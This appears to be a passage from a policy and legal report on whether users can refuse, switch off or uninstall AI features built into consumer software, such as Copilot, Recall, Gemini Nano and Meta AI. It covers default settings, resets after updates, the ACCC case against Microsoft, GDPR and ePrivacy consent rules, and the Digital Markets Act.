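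Some controls also do less than their names suggest. Several products still store conversations held in a "temporary" or "incognito" mode. Perplexity keeps them for 24 hours, Google's Gemini for 72 hours and Anthropic's Claude for 30 days.

For the audit, the researchers relied on companies' descriptions of their controls and didn't test them. They counted a product as having an off switch even if the switch was hard to find or covered only one feature. The 82% figure is therefore a generous measure of how easily people can refuse. The audit could also have missed some controls, because the researchers worked from the United States and couldn't see all the documentation that requires a login or a business contract.

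Kochar and colleagues think an off switch isn't enough. By their standard, a company should get the user's agreement before adding AI to a product, and shouldn't add it automatically through a software update. They also recognise that asking people about everything could tire them out, as cookie banners have.

### Setting resets

Even if someone finds the right switch and turns a feature off, a reset may turn it back on. In the best-documented case, some iPhone owners noticed that iOS 17, a 2023 update to the phone's operating system, had turned on two privacy settings they had switched off. The case appears in *AB 2561* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection of a bill to forbid such resets.

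The two settings were "Significant Locations" and "iPhone Analytics". The first stores a record of the places the owner goes on the phone itself, where Apple can't read it. The second sends Apple information about the phone and how its owner uses it, so people who had refused to share it may have started sharing it again without knowing. Neither is an AI feature, and the evidence that AI features get reset is weaker. It comes mostly from users, such as the iPhone owners who said updates had turned Apple Intelligence back on and the Windows users who said the Copilot app had returned.

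An update can turn a feature back on by mistake. When a company reorganises its settings, the update has to copy each person's old choices into the new version. If a choice is lost, the setting usually goes back to its default. When the default is on, this turns the feature on for people who had refused it. The company has little reason to notice, because nothing changes for everyone else.

Updates that reset settings also make it less worthwhile to switch a feature off. Suppose a feature wastes five seconds of someone's time each day, and finding the off switch takes ten minutes. The feature wastes about 30 minutes over a year, so the search is worthwhile. But if an update turns the feature back on every 90 days, each search saves only seven and a half minutes, and it makes more sense to leave the feature on. The second search should be quicker, unless the update has also moved the setting.

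Oakland Privacy, a campaign group that supported the California bill, calls this "privacy-slamming". It argues that people are too busy to keep checking all their apps for changed settings. Someone who finds that one setting has been reset may also conclude that switching features off is pointless, although one reset is poor evidence that other settings will be reset too.

Companies could prevent some of these problems by recording what each person has agreed to. Kochar and colleagues built a small demonstration with an imaginary office assistant whose user has agreed to file access and web search. Six months later, an update adds a tool that sends emails and another that tracks behaviour. The software checks each tool against the user's recorded consent and keeps both new tools off until the user approves them.

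A company may also ignore a refusal. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites an independent 2026 audit of web traffic involving Microsoft, Google and Meta. The audit found that 55% of the sites investigated set advertising cookies, small files used to track people between websites, after the user had opted out of tracking. This doesn't show that any company keeps running an AI feature after someone has switched it off, but it is a good reason not to assume that every control described in a company's documentation works.

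### The plan Australian subscribers didn't hear about

Between October 2024 and early 2025, Microsoft added Copilot to its Microsoft 365 Personal and Family subscriptions, which include Word, Excel and Outlook, and raised their prices. Australia was one of the first countries affected. A year later, the country's consumer regulator, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), took Microsoft to court over how it had told customers about the changes.

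Microsoft announced the change in a blog post and two emails to subscribers whose plans renewed automatically. The Personal plan would rise from A$109 to A$159 a year, and the Family plan from A$139 to A$179. According to the ACCC's *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians*, Microsoft told customers in these messages that they could accept Copilot and the higher price or cancel.

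Subscribers had a third option, the Classic plan, which kept their existing features at the old price without Copilot. None of the three messages mentioned it. To find it, subscribers had to open the subscription page of their Microsoft account, select "Cancel subscription" and continue to the next page.

Putting the offer in the cancellation process can help keep customers who are about to leave, but it is a poor way to inform everyone else. Many people depend on Word and Excel for work or study and would never start to cancel just to see what happened. The ACCC alleges that Microsoft deliberately hid the Classic plans so that more customers would end up on the more expensive ones. It says about 2.7 million customers were misled.

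If all 2.7 million customers had annual plans and renewed at the higher price, they would have paid Microsoft between A$108 million and A$135 million more per year, depending on how many had each plan. The real figure must be lower, because some people cancelled or found the Classic plan. The regulator, the ACCC, says that consumers' reports were critical in alerting it to the Classic plan, and that it also drew on discussions on Reddit.

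Microsoft apologised on 6 November 2025, about ten days after the ACCC filed its case. Cyber Daily's *We’re sorry! Microsoft apologises to Australian Microsoft 365 subscribers* quotes a blog post in which the company called the Classic plan an alternative "that we could have communicated more clearly". techpartner.news' *Microsoft issues apology for AI-linked subscription price hikes* reported that Microsoft also emailed subscribers and let them choose between staying on their current plan and switching to Classic with a refund.

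The refund covered the difference in price, but people had to switch by 31 December 2025 to get it. This was another default, because anyone who missed the email or put off switching kept Copilot and kept paying the higher price. Some people who tried to switch received a link that didn't work, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft apologizes to 2.7 million misled users*. Classic subscribers also had to accept that their plan "may not receive new feature updates", so refusing Copilot could mean missing other improvements.

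The ACCC welcomed the apology but is still asking the court for penalties and compensation. Microsoft had filed its defence by July 2026. Maddocks' *Necessary Innovation or Hidden Choices?* (2026) explains that the dispute is partly about when a company's silence about a cheaper product counts as misleading. The court doesn't appear to have ruled yet, so the claim that Microsoft broke the law remains an allegation.

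In Britain, the CMA opened its own investigation into the same change on 29 July 2026. British customers pay £84.99 a year for the Personal plan with Copilot and £59.99 for Classic, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises*. Microsoft no longer offers Classic to new customers.

Participants in the experiments on defaults could normally see the alternative, and many kept the default anyway. In the Australian case, if the ACCC is right, most of Microsoft's customers didn't know there was another plan, so laziness or a weak preference can't explain why they didn't choose it.

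### People who like the feature or do not mind it

Many people may leave an AI feature on because they like it, and others may not care whether it is on. The default does very little harm to someone who simply ignores a Copilot button for a year.

*The Limits of Defaults* describes an organ donation experiment that supports this view. When donating was the default, 82% of participants agreed to it, compared with 42% when it wasn't. In a third group, who had to choose with nothing selected in advance, 79% agreed. About 40% of people therefore followed the default, but nearly all of them would have agreed to donate if asked. The opt-out default added only about 3% who would otherwise have refused, while the opt-in default lost 37% who would have agreed.

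So a default can have a large effect without giving many people something they don't want. But most people approve of organ donation, and there is no reason to assume that AI features are as popular. To find out, a company would need the same three numbers for an AI feature:

- how many people keep it when it is on by default
- how many switch it on when it is off by default
- how many say yes when they have to choose

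Suppose that 90% of users keep a feature that is on by default, but only 60% would accept it if they had to choose. Then 30% of all users have the feature on but would have declined it if asked. If 85% would accept it, that figure is only 5%. The vendor would see the same 10% opt-out rate in both cases, so it can't infer what its users want from a low opt-out rate alone.

Software companies are well placed to collect these numbers because they can show different versions of a product to different users. None of the large ones appears to have published all three for an embedded AI feature. Microsoft could at least publish the third for Recall, since people decide during setup whether to save snapshots.

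Usage data would also help, if companies measured use carefully. A person who opens an assistant every week probably wants it. But an AI summary at the top of a page reaches every visitor, including those who scroll past it, and someone who opens Notion's assistant with the space bar may only have meant to type a space. Companies would learn more by counting how many people return to a feature after trying it once, or keep the text it writes.

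The available surveys can't answer the question either. The British survey that Vargas reported found people deliberately limiting their use of AI, but they could do that without wanting a particular feature off. Oakland Privacy cites YouGov polling as evidence that most people want to use privacy settings and would do so. Such polls are about data rather than AI features, and people often say they will change a setting and then don't. Requests to Which? for help removing Copilot show that some people want it gone, but people who are happy with Copilot have no reason to ask.

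In a better survey, researchers would first ask people whether they know a feature is on and where its switch is, then show them the switch and record how many turn the feature off. People who turn it off then had probably left it on because they didn't know about the switch or couldn't be bothered to look for it. Those who still leave it on presumably like it or don't mind it.

In November 2025, Microsoft emailed Australian subscribers about the plan without Copilot and offered them money to switch. Neither Microsoft nor the ACCC appears to have published how many accepted. That number would be the best evidence so far of how many people had Copilot only because they didn't know they could refuse it, although it would be hard to interpret because some people will have switched to save A$50 and others will never have opened the email.

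## European data protection law: when a feature must be off until the user agrees

Two European Union laws sometimes require a company to ask before it turns on an embedded AI feature, though neither gives people a general right to switch such features off. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, meaning any information about a person who can be identified. The older ePrivacy Directive protects people's devices and communications, and covers some information that isn't personal. The UK kept its own versions of both laws after leaving the EU.

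### A legal basis for processing

Anyone who processes personal data under the GDPR needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6, as Morgan Lewis' *GDPR* (2024) explains. The three that matter for consumer software are the person's consent, a contract with that person, and the company's legitimate interests. The company has to wait for the person to agree only if it relies on consent.

When an Echo owner asks Alexa about the weather, Amazon can rely on its contract with the owner, because it can't answer the request without processing it. A contract is a poor basis for functions the user didn't request. In a 2023 case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the EU's Court of Justice held that processing based on a contract must be "objectively indispensable" to the contract's purpose. Microsoft could hardly claim this for an AI that read people's Word documents unprompted, since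 Word worked for decades without Copilot, but it could easily claim it when a user asks Copilot for a summary.

A company that relies on legitimate interest must need the data for that interest, and the person's interests must not outweigh the company's. TechGDPR notes that the Court of Justice accepts purely commercial interests as legitimate. Chrome's scam detection would probably pass this test, since the GDPR's preamble names fraud prevention as a legitimate interest. An assistant that reads a whole mailbox to prepare suggestions in advance would be much harder to justify, because few people expect that and the mail contains a lot of information about other people.

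Many features fall in between. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, published draft guidelines on legitimate interest in October 2024. It adopted the final version on 10 November 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert.

Article 9 sets stricter rules for data about health, religion, political opinions and other sensitive subjects. Legitimate interest isn't enough to justify processing such data, and a consumer feature will usually need the person's explicit consent. Almost any mailbox contains some of this data, which is one of the best legal arguments for keeping an AI that reads email off until the user agrees.

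### What counts as consent

Article 4 defines consent as a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous sign of agreement, made through a statement or a clear action. The leading case on defaults is Planet49, which the Court of Justice decided in October 2019. The company Planet49 ran an online lottery in Germany. Entrants saw a pre-ticked box that allowed advertising cookies on their computers, and they had to untick it to refuse. The court held that this was not valid consent, because nobody could tell whether a person who left the box ticked had agreed or just hadn't noticed it.

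A feature that stays on until the user turns it off has the same problem. Recall would have had it under Microsoft's original plan to turn it on by default. The later setup screen, which asks people first, is much closer to what the court requires. But the judgment only defines what counts as consent, so a company with another legal basis can still turn a feature on without asking.

Under Article 7, withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. If Microsoft relied on consent for Copilot in Office and people gave it with one click in a pop-up, making them withdraw it separately in each app on every computer would probably break this rule. A settings reset that turned Copilot back on would be worse, because Microsoft would be processing data based on consent the person had withdrawn.

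Consent must also be specific, so a single agreement shouldn't cover unrelated purposes. Gmail's "Smart features" setting, which combines spelling suggestions with personalisation, may not meet this requirement, though Google could argue that both are parts of one service. Firefox avoids this dispute by providing a separate menu for each AI feature.

### Data protection by default

Article 25(2) applies whichever legal basis a company uses. By default, the company may process only the personal data that are necessary for each specific purpose. The rule covers how much data the company collects, what it does with them, how long it keeps them and who can see them.

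Whether this means AI features must start switched off depends on who defines the purpose. If the purpose of an email program is to send and receive email, an AI that reads every message to summarise it is unnecessary and should be off. But if the company may add "summarising messages" as a separate purpose, reading every message becomes necessary.

The stricter reading fits the article better, since otherwise a company could avoid its limits by stating a purpose for each new function. Companies can fairly reply that the article limits the data they use for a function, not which functions they offer. The article is easier to apply to what happens to data after a feature has finished its task. Once Alexa has answered a question, for example, Amazon needs a separate reason to keep the recording, and keeping it by default is difficult to defend.

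### The right to object, and features that may stay on

When a company relies on legitimate interest, Article 21 lets people object on grounds relating to their "particular situation". The company must then stop processing their data unless it can show compelling reasons to continue. For direct marketing, people can object without giving a reason, and the company must always stop.

The right to object is the nearest thing in the GDPR to an off switch, but a company can comply without building a switch. It could instead offer a web form, consider each objection and refuse some of them. An objection must relate to the person's particular situation. A therapist who objects to an AI reading patients' emails therefore has a strong case, while someone who merely finds the AI annoying may not have one.

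The right is also limited to the processing of personal data. The Meta AI ring in WhatsApp sends no messages to Meta until someone uses it, and the Copilot tile on LG televisions was a link to a website. If a button processes no personal data until the user presses it, data protection law gives the user no way to have it removed. Other laws, including the EU's Digital Markets Act, govern removal.

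Google's AI Overviews are a less certain case. A search by someone with a Google account is personal data, and Google processes it to write the summary. The person could object to that processing if Google relied on legitimate interest for it, but Google would probably answer that the summary is part of the search service the person asked for. No court or regulator appears to have decided this.

### Software that arrives on the device

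Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive, best known as the reason for cookie banners, applies whenever someone stores information on a user's device or reads information already there. Hunton's *EDPB Publishes Guidelines to Clarify Scope of EU Cookie Notice and Consent* quotes the rule, which allows this only if the user "has given his or her consent" after receiving clear information.

Article 5(3) requires consent for storage or access unless its only purpose is to transmit a communication or it is strictly necessary to provide an online service that the user has explicitly requested. Legitimate interest is not an exception, so Article 5(3) can require consent where the GDPR would not.

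The EDPB reads the article broadly. Its *Guidelines 2/2023 on Technical Scope of Art. 5(3) of ePrivacy Directive* (2023) define "information" to include things that are not personal data, such as a virus. The amount of information and how long it stays on the device don't matter. If a company's software generates information on the device, the EDPB treats the company as having stored that information too.

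On this reading, the 4-gigabyte Gemini Nano model that Chrome downloads is information that Google stores on people's computers, as Alexander Hanff argues in That Privacy Guy's *Google Chrome silently installs a 4 GB AI model on your device*. Hanff also happened to get good evidence that no user had requested the model. On 23 April 2026, he created a new Chrome profile for an automated test of websites, and no one used a keyboard or mouse in it. The Mac's log of file changes showed that Chrome started installing the model the next afternoon and finished in under 15 minutes.

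Hanff adds that Chrome works without the file, so the file can't be strictly necessary. Chrome's records also suggested that one internal setting controlled both the download and whether the on-device AI page appeared in the browser's settings. If so, users had no page where they could refuse the model until Chrome was already allowed to install it.

According to DigiconAsia, Google's defence is that its terms of service allow automatic updates to Chrome's components. This is a weak argument for consent, because the ePrivacy Directive uses the GDPR's definition of consent, which requires agreement to be specific. Accepting general terms when installing a browser is not specific agreement to an AI model that arrives years later.

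Google's better argument is that the model is part of the service. People who install a browser expect it to update itself, and every update stores files on their computers. If each new file needed consent, Chrome would have to ask before adding fonts and spelling dictionaries. Mondaq's *EDPB reiterates its broad reading of the cookie rule* (2023) criticises the "very wide reading" of storage and access on similar grounds and warns of unintended consequences. Lawmakers wrote the directive out of concern about spyware and hidden identifiers, and a model that sends no data to anyone is neither.

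The text of Article 5(3) supports Hanff's view that the download counts as storage. The main disagreement is over the necessity exception. A security fix is arguably necessary to provide a browser safely, and scam detection might be too, but "Help me write" almost certainly isn't. Since the two features share a model, Google could argue that scam detection alone justifies the download, but it would have to explain why a browser that worked for years without the model now strictly needs it.

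DigiconAsia's claim that the EDPB's final guidelines of October 2024 explicitly cover software such as AI models seems doubtful. LexisNexis' *EDPB’s final EU ePrivacy Article 5(3) ‘cookie rule’ Guidelines* (2024) found only limited differences from the 2023 draft, whose worked examples concern techniques such as tracking pixels and unique identifiers. In any case, the guidelines are not binding, and only a court can settle the question.

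The argument also depends on how the model reached the device. If the manufacturer installs the model at the factory, the laptop has no user yet, so the manufacturer may not need anyone's consent. The storage rule applies more clearly if the same model arrives in a later update.

An index such as Recall's is easier to classify than a model. Microsoft's software creates the snapshots and searchable text on the user's device, which counts as storage under the EDPB's guidelines. Someone who switches Recall on has asked for this storage, so the current opt-in version should comply. The 2024 plan to turn it on by default would have conflicted with Article 5(3), even though the snapshots never leave the PC.

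### A screen recorder that sends nothing

Suppose Anna sends Ben a message, and a recorder like Recall saves a picture of it on Ben's laptop. Anna wants the picture deleted. Her GDPR rights are against the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to process the data.

The GDPR doesn't apply to purely personal or household activities, and keeping a searchable record of one's own chats at home seems to be one. So although Ben looks like the controller because he switched the recorder on, he probably has no duties to Anna under the GDPR.

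This household exemption has limits. In 2014 the Court of Justice considered a Czech man's home security camera that also filmed the public street, and held that his recording was therefore not purely personal. It is unclear how this applies to recording a screen, which shows what other people have chosen to send its owner. The exemption does not cover Ben if he is Anna's lawyer and records her emails at work. He or his firm is then the controller, and Anna can hold them to all the usual duties.

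Anna's other candidate is Microsoft, though lawyers could argue either way. One view is that Microsoft only supplies a tool, as a camera maker does, and never receives the snapshots. The GDPR puts its duties on controllers and on those who process data for them. For the makers of products, its preamble says only that regulators should encourage them to consider data protection.

The opposing view is that Microsoft is a controller because it decides whether the recorder exists, how often it saves the screen and what its filter leaves out. A party can be a controller without seeing the data. The Court of Justice held in 2018 that the Jehovah's Witnesses' organisation in Finland could be jointly responsible for notes its members took while preaching door to door, even if it never had access to them. The GDPR's preamble also states that the regulation still applies to controllers who provide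 the means for household processing.

The camera comparison is probably better than the Finnish one for a recorder the user chose to switch on. The Finnish organisation coordinated the preaching and had its own reasons for wanting it done, whereas Microsoft gains nothing from Ben's snapshots beyond a possible sale. The camera comparison is less convincing for a recorder that is on by default. If Ben never made a choice, it is odd to say that he decided the purpose, and Microsoft is the only other party that could have decided it.

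Even if Microsoft were a controller, it could do little for Anna because it can't find her message among Ben's encrypted snapshots. Giving Microsoft that ability would make Recall far more dangerous. Article 5(3) doesn't help her either, because it requires consent from the person using the device, who is Ben.

Anna would have more rights if Ben's assistant sent her message to a company's server, because the company would then be processing it and she could object. The on-device design leaves her with nobody to complain to, but it protects her better in practice because her message stays more private.

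Article 5(1) of the ePrivacy Directive could also protect bystanders when a feature uses the cloud. It forbids outsiders from intercepting or monitoring communications without the consent of "the users concerned", and it has covered webmail and messaging apps since December 2020. If "the users concerned" means everyone in the conversation, a company could hardly offer automatic cloud summaries of a group chat. Another reading is that the rule protects a message only in transit, so a recipient may share it with an assistant once it arrives. No European court appears to have decided which reading applies to AI assistants.

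### What regulators have decided

Regulators have said little about defaults for embedded AI. The closest case concerned Snapchat's assistant, My AI. In October 2023 the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, issued a preliminary notice alleging that Snap had not properly assessed the privacy risks to users, particularly children aged 13 to 17. A final notice could have stopped Snap from offering My AI in the UK until it completed a proper assessment. Snap rewrote its assessment, and in May 2024 the ICO closed the case without taking action.

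The case shows that a regulator can threaten to take an embedded feature off the market. But the ICO was enforcing the duty to assess risks before processing starts. It did not rule on whether My AI should have been off by default or whether people should have been able to remove it. No EU authority appears to have decided either question for an embedded AI feature.

There also seems to have been no formal action over Chrome's model. Each country enforces its own version of the ePrivacy rules, which can make complaints difficult. In April 2026 Hanff complained to Malta's regulator about Anthropic, whose Claude Desktop program had installed files in several other companies' browsers. According to That Privacy Guy's *GTA 6, player profiling and the law*, the regulator replied that people in Malta have no protection under the ePrivacy directive against a technology company established elsewhere.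 This is Hanff's own account of the reply. Other countries take a very different view. France's regulator, for example, fined Google €100 million in 2020 for placing advertising cookies without consent.

### What the Digital Omnibus would change

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR, the ePrivacy Directive and other digital laws. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, must both agree to it. The Council settled its position on 21 October 2026, according to its *Digital rulebook* (2026) of the same date.

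| Subject | Law in December 2026 | Commission's proposal | Council's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storing or reading information on a device | Consent, with two exceptions | Move to the GDPR where personal data are involved | Keep in the ePrivacy Directive, with more exceptions |
| Browser signal with the user's tracking choices | No general duty to obey it | Websites must obey it | Rejected |
| Asking again | No fixed period | Not for at least six months | Not for four months after a yes or a no |
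| Definition of personal data | Broad | Narrower | Unchanged |
| AI and legitimate interest | Possible, case by case | Stated explicitly | Stated for training, with a right to object |

The Commission's plan would have split the rules for embedded AI features between the GDPR and the ePrivacy Directive. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* explains that only storage or access involving personal data would move to the GDPR. Recall's index would therefore have moved, while Chrome's model, which contains nothing about the computer's owner, would presumably have stayed under the ePrivacy Directive.

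The member states rejected that plan along with the browser signal. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that France and Germany feared harm to European businesses. Germany still voted against the final position, as did Austria and Estonia. Germany also wanted to let websites ask again after three months. The browser signal would have carried people's choices about tracking, so it would not have worked as a master switch for AI.

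A four-month pause between consent requests could matter more for AI features if it applied whenever a company needs consent to use someone's device. Someone asked once every four months would take more than six years to see 20 requests, while apps that offer "maybe later" can currently show that many in weeks.

White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the Council would no longer require consent for storage or access needed to provide a service, measure an audience or keep the user's device secure. A broad security exception might let a company install an AI feature along with a security fix without asking for consent.

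An earlier draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) of 21 May, guarded against this by allowing a security update without consent only if it came in its own package and did "not in any way change the functionality of the software". Users would also have to be told about each update in advance and be able to turn off automatic installation. The May exception could cover the list of revoked security certificates that Chrome unpacked in Hanff's test, but not the Gemini Nano model that it unpacked at the same time.

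The same draft states that companies may have a legitimate interest in deploying AI as well as in developing it. Including deployment would make it easier to keep an embedded feature on by default. The provision would not override any law that explicitly requires consent, which should include Article 5(3). The draft would also relax the ban on using sensitive data in AI, but not for sensitive information that people type into a working AI system.

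Groups on both sides of the debate have objected. In *The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the digital rights network EDRi welcomed the Council's first compromise, in March, for dropping several of the most dangerous changes, but still wanted lawmakers to reject the whole package. The software industry group BSA complained that the Council's drafts allowed only "extremely narrow" exemptions from consent.

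Parliament has yet to agree its own position. Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that Parliament's political groups were still far apart in early October. The privacy group noyb counted more than 1,000 proposed amendments on the GDPR and ePrivacy in its *Ranking* (2026). Rudl expects Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, and it can start negotiating a final text with the Council only after that.

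## European platform, consumer and AI law: removal, redress and their gaps

Data protection law can't force a company to remove a button that processes no personal data, but the European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (DMA, 2022) sometimes can, because it gives people a right to uninstall software whether or not the software uses their data. Lawmakers wrote the DMA to stop the largest technology companies from shutting out competitors, so the help it gives people who want no AI at all is mostly a side effect.

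The DMA binds only gatekeepers, the large platform companies that the European Commission has designated, and only for the services on the Commission's list. A service normally qualifies if it has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU, and its owner has an EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion or a market value of at least €75 billion. Windows, Android and iOS are on the list. LG's television software isn't, so LG had no duty under the DMA to let people delete the Copilot tile. Microsoft's Edge browser isn't on the list either. The EU's General Court upheld Edge's exclusion in September 2026, as Thurrott (2026) reported in *EU General Court Confirms That Microsoft Edge is Not a Gatekeeper*.

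### The right to uninstall

Under Article 6(3), a gatekeeper must let people "easily un-install any software applications" on its operating system. It must also let them easily change default settings that steer them to its own products. An Android owner, for example, must be able to choose an assistant other than Gemini.

A gatekeeper can refuse to let users remove software only if it is essential for the operating system or device to work and other companies technically cannot offer it as a separate product. The Settings app probably meets both conditions. Web browsers and chatbots fail the second because other companies already offer them separately, as Mozilla does with Firefox.

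Article 13, the anti-circumvention rule, bars gatekeepers from undermining these duties through contracts, technical means or interface design. They also may not make a choice unduly difficult or give worse service to people who exercise it. Deceptive design can therefore break the law if it discourages someone from uninstalling an app.

Google and its critics disagree about what "uninstall" means. In July 2025 the digital rights network EDRi and five other groups asked the Commission to investigate Google's parent company, Alphabet. According to EDRi's *Complaint against Alphabet Inc* (2025), Alphabet argued at a public workshop that disabling an Android app amounts to uninstalling it, because only "remnants of the code" stay on the phone. To test this, the groups disabled Google's preinstalled apps and switched them back on without an internet connection. The apps still worked, so the phone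 must have kept them whole. A Google lawyer told the groups that six of these apps take up less than 570 megabytes when disabled.

The groups also complained that the apps are hard to disable. People can uninstall an ordinary app by holding down its icon, but to disable Google's own apps they have to search through the settings. They then see a warning that Android and other apps "may no longer function as intended".

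The groups have the better reading of the DMA. It requires that users be able to uninstall apps, and Google's own help pages use "uninstall" to mean removal when they explain how to get rid of Chrome on a computer. Alphabet has a point that many people won't notice the difference between disabling an app and removing it, since a disabled app doesn't run. The Commission does not appear to have ruled on the groups' complaint, which concerned apps such as Chrome, Gmail and Maps. Their argument would also cover the Gemini app on phones where it is preinstalled.

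### Applications and parts of the system

The right to uninstall covers only a "software application", which the DMA defines as "any digital product or service that runs on an operating system". The Copilot app in Windows is clearly covered because it has its own entry in the list of installed apps, Windows works without it, and many companies offer rival chatbots. The Gemini app is also clearly covered.

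AI with no app of its own is harder to classify. A company could call almost anything part of the operating system, and Microsoft used to treat Edge that way. In its March 2026 compliance report, Microsoft says it turned Edge and Bing into removable applications in Europe because the DMA treats web browsing and web search as distinct from an operating system. The DMA also lists virtual assistants separately from operating systems. By Microsoft's reasoning, an assistant should count as an application however tightly it is built into Windows.

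That argument works for software that people give instructions to, but it is weaker for language models such as Phi Silica, which other software uses in the background. It also doesn't clearly cover the Copilot button in Word. Word is an application and people can remove it, but the DMA doesn't say whether they must be able to remove one function and keep the rest.

No court or regulator appears to have decided whether Apple must let users uninstall Apple Intelligence. Apple can argue that it is a set of functions inside iOS, like the spelling checker, with nothing separate to uninstall. Critics can answer that Apple markets it under its own name and that iPhones work well with it switched off, so it can't be essential. The answer may differ by function, since other companies already offer image generators but can't easily replace the software that summarises an iPhone's notifications. Apple's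 existing switch disables the features without removing them.

The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* page, a set of questions and answers about Android, describes the Gemini Nano models on Android phones as part of the operating system, though not in the context of deleting them. That description supports rival companies' right to use the models, but Google could quote it against an owner who wants to delete them, to argue that a model isn't an application.

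Google would still struggle to use the exception for essential software. The Commission is requiring it to let other companies install their own models on Android phones, so Google can hardly claim that nobody else could supply one. A better reason for keeping the model is that other companies' apps may depend on it. But Microsoft made the Windows image generator a separate, removable package, and Google could presumably do something similar.

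The law gives users less help in removing the copy of Gemini Nano that Chrome downloads to a Windows PC. Article 6(3) covers software on the gatekeeper's own operating system, and Windows doesn't belong to Google. Microsoft must let the PC's owner uninstall Chrome, but the owner has no legal right to keep Chrome and remove the model.

### What Microsoft does differently in Europe

Microsoft made several changes to Windows to comply with the DMA, some of them only in Europe. Most have little to do with AI.

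| Part of Windows | PCs set up in Europe | PCs set up elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Edge | Removable | Not removable |
| Bing in Windows search | Removable | Not removable, though Microsoft is testing an off switch |
| Microsoft Store | Removable | Not removable |
| Web links in Windows itself | Open in the user's chosen browser | Sometimes open in Edge |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot app | Not installed automatically | Installed automatically on PCs with the Microsoft 365 desktop apps |
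| Copilot app | Removable | Removable |
| Recall | Removable | Removable |

"Europe" here means the European Economic Area plus Switzerland, but not Britain. Windows uses the country selected during PC setup, not the setting for things like date formats that can be changed later. Changing the setup country requires a factory reset, so unofficial tools such as zoicware's script edit the file of regional rules instead.

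The only difference in the table that concerns an AI app is the treatment of Microsoft 365 Copilot. Microsoft notified administrators that it would install the app automatically between mid-June and mid-July 2026 unless they opted out, but not for customers in the EEA. Microsoft gave no reason in the notice, but Notebookcheck thought competition law was the likely explanation. That makes sense, because the Commission had spent years investigating how Microsoft bundled its Teams app with Office, and in September 2025 Microsoft made binding commitments to sell Office without Teams at a lower price. Installing another app alongside Office could have raised similar objections.

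Europeans have also received some AI features later than users elsewhere. Microsoft left the EEA out of its preview of Copilot in Windows while it was rolling out its first DMA changes in early 2024, according to its post *Previewing changes in Windows to comply with the Digital Markets Act* (2023, later updated). Apple held back Apple Intelligence from European iPhones until spring 2025, blaming the DMA. A delay suits people who don't want the feature, but it doesn't give them a right to refuse it, and the company decides when it ends.

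Some changes have spread beyond Europe. Microsoft made its Camera and Photos apps removable worldwide and stopped promoting Edge to people changing their default browser. Clubic's *Le monde entier va pouvoir virer Bing de Windows 11* (2026) reported that in June 2026 Microsoft was testing the switch for turning off Bing outside Europe for the first time, two years after Europeans got one. But Microsoft still limits removal of Edge to Europe. Mozilla complained in *100 Days Later* in October that Microsoft was steering Windows and Copilot users to Edge "everywhere the law lets it". Mozilla has an interest because it makes a competing browser, but the table supports its complaint.

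Article 5(2) of the DMA also requires a gatekeeper to get consent before it combines personal data from a listed service with data from its other services. Google, for example, would need a user's consent to feed their YouTube history into a separate Gemini service. If the user refused, Google couldn't ask again for the same purpose for a year, much longer than the four-month pause the Council wants for other consent requests. Refusing keeps the data separate but doesn't necessarily turn Gemini off.

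### Opening Android to other assistants

The Commission issued its main decision on embedded AI under the DMA on 16 July 2026, after proceedings that began in January. It concerned Article 6(7), which requires gatekeepers to give other companies the same access to an operating system's features as their own services get.

Gemini can do things on an Android phone that other assistants mostly can't, such as responding to a spoken wake word, reading the screen and operating other apps. The decision requires Google to open 11 such features to competitors free of charge. They fall into four groups:

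- starting an assistant, for example by voice or with the home button
- gathering context from apps, sensors and the screen
- acting in other apps or changing the phone's settings
- using the phone's hardware and AI models

Google must do most of this by 1 August 2027, but has another year to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at the same time. The Commission imposed no fine because such proceedings specify what a company must do and don't judge whether it has broken the law (European Commission, *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android*, 2026).

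Bruegel (2026), a Brussels think tank, called the case the first important test of whether the EU would use the DMA to keep one company from winning the whole market for AI services. Seen that way, the decision is a substantial step. About 60% of mobile users in Europe have an Android phone, and those who want an assistant but distrust Google should eventually be able to choose one that works as well as Google's.

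The decision does much less for someone who wants no assistant. It doesn't require Google to make Gemini removable, leave it off by default or provide a master switch. Users do have to consent before another company's assistant gets access to a feature, so those assistants will at least be opt-in.

Bystanders may even be worse off. One of the Commission's examples is an assistant that suggests a restaurant while its user is chatting with a friend, which means it has to process the friend's messages. The user will have consented, but nobody asks the friend. From 2027, more companies will be able to offer this kind of assistant.

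To reduce such risks, Google may limit five of the most sensitive features, including reading context and operating apps, to companies that meet privacy and security standards. Google will help certify those companies, alongside independent firms. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis of the decision, warns that this gives Google back some of the discretion the Commission's April draft had taken away. The safeguard is reasonable for software that can read everything on the screen, but Google is an awkward choice to run it because it benefits if fewer competitors qualify.

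### Meta AI and its competitors in WhatsApp

The DMA's right to uninstall doesn't cover the Meta AI button in WhatsApp, because the Commission has designated WhatsApp but no Meta operating system. Users can remove the button by uninstalling WhatsApp.

Italy's competition authority came closest to addressing the AI button when it opened a case against Meta in July 2025 under Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which forbids companies to abuse a dominant position. It suspected Meta of tying, which means using a popular product to push a separate one on people, because Meta had placed its AI assistant prominently in WhatsApp, including in the search bar, without users having asked for it. The authority worried that Meta would win customers for Meta AI without having to offer a better assistant, and that people would find it hard to switch once the assistant had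 learned about them.

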